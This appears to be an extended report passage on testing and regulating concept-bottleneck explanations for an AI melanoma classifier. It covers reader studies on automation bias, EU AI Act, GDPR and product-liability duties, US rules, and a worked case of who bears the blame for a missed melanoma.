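An error rate of 5 in 20 is higher than most hospitals would accept, and dermatologists who notice it may become more suspicious of the AI. This affects both plain AI and AI with concepts, so the comparison between them remains fair. To estimate accuracy in real use, the hospital can put the measured values of a and r into the formula above, with p from its own validation of the model. It is safer to treat the measured r as a best case, since doctors who rarely see an error may be less alert to one.

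#### Scoring the answers

Agreeing with a wrong output doesn't prove that the dermatologist followed it, because both she and the model can misjudge a difficult mole. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. That rule includes mistakes the resident would have made anyway. The unaided condition measures how often such mistakes happen without the model. If 30% of unaided dermatologists call certain melanomas nevi, and 63% do so after the model does, the model's influence accounts for about 33 percentage points.

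The study should also record whether the dermatologist would remove the mole. In the 2024 study, participants could choose "nevus (leave in)", "nevus (excise)" or "melanoma", but both nevus answers counted as the same in the accuracy figures. The difference between those two answers matters greatly to a patient with a melanoma, because a laboratory can examine a mole that a doctor removes.

Tests should record clinicians' confidence separately from their diagnoses. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes became more or less confident after seeing AI output without changing their reading. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. If explanations raise confidence equally for right and wrong diagnoses, they make errors harder to catch later, because a confident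 doctor has less reason to ask a colleague.

#### How much to show

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that crowd workers recognised individual concepts less reliably as lists grew longer, and the practitioners in the chemotherapy study skipped long explanations. Showing three to five concepts is a sensible starting point. Showing only the concept the model is most confident about, as in the 2025 study, is easier to read but can leave out a concept that determined the model's prediction. The hospital could randomly assign some dermatologists to see the full list, to find out whether those who see the short one miss more errors.

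It is also worth testing whether the content of the explanation matters. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a study of insulin doses in which researchers shuffled the explanations in ten cases without telling the clinicians. A hospital could likewise show some dermatologists concept lists that belong to other moles. If they did just as well with the wrong lists, any benefit of the right ones would have come from something other than the concepts. The hospital should tell participants beforehand that some information may be false, and afterwards which information was.

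#### From test images to patients

In both melanoma studies, half of the lesions were melanomas, while most moles in a clinic are harmless. Such differences in prevalence affect readers' judgments. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists working without AI on a set with many extra cancers had much higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. A dermatologist who expects a melanoma in every second image may overrule a prediction of "nevus" more readily than she would in the clinic.

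If the test goes well, the hospital should therefore repeat it on a small scale with patients. The review of diagnostic tools describes a suitable procedure, used in a clinical study of a commercial AI system without concept explanations. Dermatologists first examined each lesion and recorded a plan, then saw the AI's result and could revise the plan. Unnecessary removals of harmless moles fell by 19.2%. When testing a model with concept explanations, the hospital should keep both plans, the displayed scores and any corrections. It should also follow up the moles that doctors left in place, since a melanoma among them may take months to become apparent.

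## Meeting legal duties and settling who answers for an error

If a hospital has kept both of a dermatologist's plans, the displayed scores and her corrections, it can reconstruct much of what happened to a patient. The law determines who has to hand over those records and who pays if the patient was harmed. None of the main rules mentions concept scores, and some that people cite in favour of explainable AI don't apply to a melanoma classifier.

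### The AI Act: output that a hospital can interpret

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety parts of products, that need an outside assessment under a law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Devices Regulation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the vast majority of AI-enabled medical devices need such an assessment, so a melanoma classifier sold to hospitals will almost certainly be high-risk through Annex I.

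The Act calls the company behind the system the provider and the hospital the deployer. In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. But the instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". On a natural reading, a provider could comply without explaining individual outputs, as long as hospitals can interpret and use them appropriately.

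Concept scores are one way to comply with Article 13. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that help providers do so, because they "directly provide information relevant to explain the system's output". A concept score provides such information only if it reflects what the model computed. Article 13 also requires the instructions to be complete and correct. A provider that displays a score for "blue-white veil" should therefore state how often the score matches dermatologists' judgements, on which skin tones, and what the tests for leakage and wrong evidence found. The Act doesn't name these tests, so the hospital should ask for them.

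Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) suits this well because they can correct individual concept scores, but a button that rejects the whole diagnosis would also let them override the system.

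The same article requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest standard, and a provider might try to meet it with a paragraph in the manual. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who saw explanations still agreed with about two-thirds of the model's wrong outputs. A hospital that wants effective oversight needs results from its own reader study, whether or not the Act requires them.

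### Which date binds a melanoma classifier

The Digital Omnibus on AI (2026), an amending regulation, postponed these duties. Systems that are high-risk under Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk under Annex I, including the melanoma classifier, from 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) links the postponement to delays in the technical standards and guidance that companies need in order to comply.

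A hospital that buys a classifier in 2027 may wait much longer for Articles 13 and 14 to apply to it. Under the Omnibus, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which may help some public hospitals. A private clinic could use an unchanged model for years without either article applying.

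The duties may also shrink. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because a product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements it may limit include Articles 13 and 14. A separate reform, the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), could go further by amending the list of product laws in Annex I. Taylor Wessing expect that, if it passes, the AI Act will apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

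On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to support removing overlapping requirements for AI devices. The Romanian news site Calea Europeană, in *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, reports that the committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. Parliament scheduled a plenary vote for 14 to 17 December, after which it would have to negotiate with the member states' governments. The German inspection association TÜV-Verband, whose members earn money from inspections, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

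Because so much is unsettled, a hospital shouldn't rely on the statute alone for these protections. It can write the content of Articles 13 and 14 into the purchase contract, which binds the vendor from the day both sides sign.

### Can the patient demand an explanation?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

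The Article 86 right to an explanation covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would not apply to the missed melanoma if the classifier is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. The Omnibus recognises that a product can come under both Annex III and Annex I, which covers medical devices. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, so software that decides who sees a doctor first could give patients this right even if it is also a medical device.

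The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Article 86. But the Omnibus did postpone until December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that the Article 86 right covers no systems until then.

Where the right does apply, the hospital has to explain the decision, which takes more than explaining the model. Concept scores could supply some of the main elements, but the patient would also need to know whether a dermatologist examined her and how much weight the model's output carried. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) says the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, the right is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers few systems and "lingers in the shadow" of the one in the General Data Protection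 Regulation (GDPR).

#### What the GDPR does and doesn't require

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind that Article 22 regulates, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not require every algorithmic decision to be interpretable, although people often claim that it does.

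If a dermatologist examines the mole and decides for herself, the decision isn't solely automated. If a clinic sends home everyone whose mole the model labels "nevus", the decision is solely automated, and the clinic would also need a special legal ground, such as the patient's explicit consent, because health data are involved. A doctor who approves sixty outputs an hour falls between these cases. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Lawyers could make the same argument about a diagnostic score that doctors almost never question.

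In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company might instead tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must disclose it to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

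A CBM can produce the kind of answer the Court suggested, such as "if the network had been irregular, the output would have been melanoma". But the explanation must describe the procedure that "actually" produced the result. A list of plausible dermatological signs may not do that if it comes from a separate explanation model or from scores that carry hidden information. Under the ruling, companies may still use a black-box model if they can explain its decisions truthfully in some other way.

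Patients also have the GDPR's ordinary right of access, which gets less attention and doesn't depend on how automated a decision was. Concept scores stored under a patient's name are very likely her personal data, so she could ask for them even if the dermatologist made the decision alone, but she may have no right to have the hospital explain them.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes these as still under negotiation.

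### Product liability: a black box is no shelter

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) matters more to an injured patient, because it requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A 1985 directive still governs earlier products. A doctor's negligence remains a matter for national law.

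The patient normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, which is hard without the manufacturer's files. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with trade secrets protected. The court can also require that evidence to be easy to understand. Concept scores might meet that requirement, but a printout of 512 unnamed features is unlikely to.

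The court presumes a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

A broader presumption also applies when, even after disclosure, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or its causal role. If she shows that the defect or causal role is at least likely, the court has to presume it, although the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. The directive's preamble gives the need to explain an AI system's inner workings as an example of such difficulty.

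A manufacturer therefore can't count on opacity as a defence. If nobody can explain the output, the presumption may help the patient. A faithful concept record gives the manufacturer evidence to rebut that presumption, perhaps by showing that the model scored every sign correctly and flagged the lesion, but the clinic ignored it. The record can also count against the manufacturer if the photograph contradicts a recorded score. An unfaithful record is worse because it could persuade a court to reject a sound claim.

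One missed melanoma doesn't prove a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the instructions warned that the model misses 8 in 100 melanomas, a single miss is consistent with the product working as described. Evidence that the model's "irregular network" score depends on rulers in the image would make a much stronger case.

### American rules

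#### The FDA and the limits of "independent review"

In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices: Guiding Principles* with the Canadian and British regulators. The principles recommend that developers tell users about a device's intended use, development, performance and limitations, and explain the basis for its outputs when that information is available. They are not binding and don't single out concept-based explanations as a preferred form.

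Explanations have a more direct legal role in the rules on software that supports clinical decisions. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some of this software from regulation as a device if it meets four conditions. It must:

- not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain other signals and patterns;
- display or analyse medical information about a patient;
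- support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
- let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

Even if concept scores satisfy the last condition, they can't free a vendor's melanoma model from FDA review, because software must meet all four conditions and the model analyses images. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, still excludes software that analyses medical images from the exemption, and the agency counts dermatological photographs taken for a medical purpose as medical images. Even a perfectly faithful CBM would therefore remain a device. The exemption might cover separate software that makes a recommendation from signs the dermatologist typed in herself, but not the software that finds those signs in the photograph.

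#### Following the model, or overruling it

Under American malpractice law, which is mainly state law, a doctor is generally liable if a patient is injured because she fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful doctor in her specialty would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that this rule protects doctors who give standard care, whatever the AI recommended. A doctor who follows unusual AI advice that turns out badly is more exposed to liability. They thought this could encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

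Experiments with members of the public suggest how jurors might react. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors in invented cases. Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting its advice to give non-standard care did not protect her in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, found that people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had flagged it. Neither experiment tested concept explanations, and neither can predict the outcome of a real trial, where jurors hear experts and deliberate.

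Concept-based explanations could make the record more damaging for a doctor who overrules a correct model. She can say that such software often raises false alarms if the record shows only that it flagged melanoma. But if the record shows that it flagged an irregular network at a marked spot, a lawyer can enlarge the photograph and ask whether she saw it. The explanation gives her some protection if the named sign is plainly absent, because she can point to that as her reason for disagreeing.

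The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose member boards discipline doctors, advised in 2024 that a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be prepared to give a rationale, and that one who departs from it should document why. Under that advice, it is not enough for a doctor to say that the model classified the lesion as a nevus, and copying the model's concept list into the notes shouldn't be enough either.

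### A missed melanoma, step by step

Suppose an EU clinic photographed a mole in May 2027 and analysed the image with a concept bottleneck model (CBM) that its manufacturer first sold that February. The dermatologist left the mole in place, and in 2029 a pathologist diagnosed it as melanoma. The Product Liability Directive applies, assuming the country transposed it on time. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act did not yet bind the manufacturer, so the clinic has to rely on its contract to get technical information.

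The model is the invented one from earlier, with weights of 2.0 for an irregular network, 3.0 for a veil and −1.5 for symmetry, and a constant of −1.0. It outputs "melanoma" at a probability of 50% or more. An expert goes through the record:

| Step | What the clinic recorded | What the expert finds | Whom this points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Sharpness 0.41, though the manual requires 0.60; no warning | One edge of the mole is blurred | The clinic, if staff skipped a check; the manufacturer, if the software should have rejected the image |
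| Concept scores | Irregular network 0.20, veil 0.10, symmetry 0.80 | The network is plainly irregular; the other scores look reasonable | The manufacturer, unless the blur caused the error |
| Weighting | Sum −1.5; melanoma 18% | With the network at 1.0, the sum is 0.1 and the probability 52% | Apparently not the weights |
| Display | "Nevus, 82%", with symmetry as the only reason; other scores one click away | The dermatologist opened the full list | Nobody, since she saw the network score |
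| Clinician's response | First plan "remove"; network score changed to 0.50; final plan "leave in" | The output was still "nevus", now at 71% | The dermatologist, and whoever should have explained the scale |

In the last row, the dermatologist noticed the irregular network and tried to correct the model. She entered 0.50 because she thought the irregularity was moderate, but the developers had trained the predictor on labels of 0 and 1, so 0.50 meant halfway between "absent" and "present". Part of the fault lies with the manufacturer if the manual never explained this, or with the clinic if the manual did but the clinic never trained her. The tribunal can still ask why she let an output of 71% outweigh her plan to remove the mole, given that she had found nothing new on the patient's skin.

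If she had never opened the full list, the display would matter more. A manufacturer that made "symmetrical" the only reason shown by default would have to justify hiding a score that could reverse the output. If the clinic had chosen the short display to save time, the clinic would have to justify hiding the score instead. The clinic's managers would also have to explain their choice if the clinic had raised the cut-off to 60% to reduce referrals, because even a correct network score would then not have produced "melanoma".

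#### A concept that rests on the wrong evidence

So far, blur seems to explain the score of 0.20, and the nurse who took the photograph seems responsible for it. To test this, the expert blurs 100 sharp photographs of moles with irregular networks to the same degree. If the network score stays above 0.5 in 88 of them, blur is unlikely to have been the main cause.

She then adds a ruler to the patient's still-blurred photograph, and the score rises from 0.20 to 0.85. After repeating this on other photographs, with a patch of plain skin as a control, she concludes that the detector depends on rulers. The clinic had stopped using them. The finding suggests that the manufacturer is mainly responsible, because it should have tested the detector without rulers or warned its customers. The finding would suggest that the clinic was responsible only if the manual had told staff to include a ruler.

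A tribunal that assumed the concept's name was accurate would have blamed the wrong person. It might also have recommended better cameras, which would not have reduced the risk to later patients.

#### A score that carries hidden information

Leakage can make the trace unreliable at the weighting step. The 52% figure is misleading if this model's predictor also uses a network score of 1.0 as a sign of melanoma.

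The expert can look up the scores the detector gives to nevi with plainly irregular networks. If the typical score is 0.60, putting that into the patient's record gives a sum of −0.7 and a probability of 33%, so the output is still "nevus". The expert can then no longer tell the tribunal that a correct network score would have caught the melanoma. The manufacturer may still be at fault for the way it trained the model, but the patient has lost her simplest argument about causation, and it is no longer fair to tell the dermatologist that entering 1.0 was the obvious remedy.

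#### Who pays

Compensation depends on both the errors and whether removing the mole in 2027 would have changed the outcome, which a pathologist or oncologist has to estimate. If it would have, the patient may have claims against both the manufacturer and the clinic. Under the directive, a doctor's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to her, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the clinic afterwards. The manufacturer also can't exclude its liability to her by contract.

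The disciplinary tribunal judges only the dermatologist's conduct, based on what she could have known in May 2027. She could see the network on the patient's skin, but she could not have discovered that the detector depended on rulers.

### The records that make the trace possible

The expert's work depends on files that most clinics would not keep by default. For each patient, the clinic needs:

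- the original photograph, the camera type, and the result of any quality check or warning;
- the version numbers of the model and concept list, and the cut-off in force;
- the exact concept scores, any unnamed residual and the final sum, all before rounding;
- the screen as the dermatologist saw it, and what she opened;
- her plan before she saw the output, every score she changed, her final plan and her reason.

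The manufacturer should keep a working copy of every version it has sold, with the label decisions behind each concept, the concepts it dropped and why, and the test results for that version. Since a company can go bankrupt or withdraw a product, the hospital should arrange for an independent party to hold a copy of the model. The hospital should also keep its own training records and reader-study results, which help show whether the dermatologist received proper support.

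The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is too short for patient-level records. Once its duties apply, Article 26 will require deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But the melanoma in the example came to light after two years, and product liability claims can generally arise up to 10 years after a product reached the market, or up to 25 for injuries slow to appear. The sensible minimum is to keep these records as long as the rest of the patient's file. Storage is cheap, since 10,000 photographs of 5 megabytes each take up 50 gigabytes, but health data need strict access controls and a lawful reason for keeping them.

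Each entry should record the time and the user's name, and any later change should be detectable. A reason that a dermatologist types after hearing of a complaint is much weaker evidence than one she typed on the day of the decision.

### When showing reasons shifts the blame

A detailed record can be used against the person whose clicks it contains. A dermatologist who sees only "nevus, 82%" can argue that she had no way to check the model, but if the output also lists concepts, the manufacturer can reply that she saw all the model's reasons and approved them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

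Part of the manufacturer's reply can be fair if a displayed concept was plainly wrong, because a competent dermatologist who looked should have noticed. The reply is unfair if every displayed concept was correct and the fault lay in the weights or in an unlisted feature, or if the clinic gave her only two minutes per patient.

Legislators encourage the shift when they treat a human reviewer as a complete safeguard. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter told IAPP in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, adding that oversight creates new problems. Article 14 rightly puts the duty to make oversight possible on the provider, and a dermatologist's signature doesn't prove that the provider fulfilled it.

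American law may favour the manufacturer more. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device usually satisfies its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. A manufacturer could argue that the concept list was part of that warning. This argument is weak if the scores were unreliable and the manufacturer knew or should have known it.

A reader study can provide a fairer benchmark than hindsight. Suppose the hospital had planted similar errors in its test, and 70% of its dermatologists accepted them with the explanations on screen. The tribunal could then hardly call one dermatologist's acceptance unusually careless, and it would have much more reason to ask why the hospital deployed the system. The figure wouldn't automatically excuse her, because a whole profession can fall short of reasonable care, but the tribunal should see it before judging her.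 The hospital could also promise in writing not to discipline staff solely for accepting an output that most of their colleagues accepted in testing.

### Concepts that make a model look sound

Whoever chooses the concepts shapes what a forum can find out. Suppose an irregular network contributes 1.0 to a mole's melanoma score, a blue-white veil 0.5, and a ruler in the image 2.5. The ruler accounts for 62.5% of the total. If the manufacturer displays only "clinical concepts" and rescales them to 100%, the dermatologist sees "irregular network 67%, blue-white veil 33%". Both percentages come from real contributions, but the explanation is misleading because it omits the largest one.

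A developer can get the same effect less visibly. It can leave "ruler" off the list of concepts when it builds a CBM, so that the score for "irregular network" ends up carrying information about the ruler. It can give a vague unit a respectable clinical name, or try several lists and publish the one that dermatologists find most convincing. None of this requires an intention to deceive, since a team that removes odd-looking concepts because they confuse users may believe it is improving the product.

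The law covers some of these practices. Instructions that present the rescaled figures as the model's full reasoning would hardly be "complete, correct and clear", as Article 13 will require. A court may presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence of the ruler's contribution after being ordered to disclose it. But a court can't order a company to disclose the score for a concept the company never measured. The law therefore gives a careless developer little reason to measure other concepts, unless safety rules or a customer's contract require it.

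The hospital should therefore write part of the concept list itself. The list should include the signs that dermatologists use, as well as things that ought not to matter, such as rulers, hair, pen marks, skin tone and the type of camera. The contract should oblige the vendor to test all of them, report each concept it removed or renamed, and show the combined contribution of everything that doesn't appear on the screen. The hospital should then choose and pay an auditor to repeat the tests on the hospital's own photographs, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the vendor.
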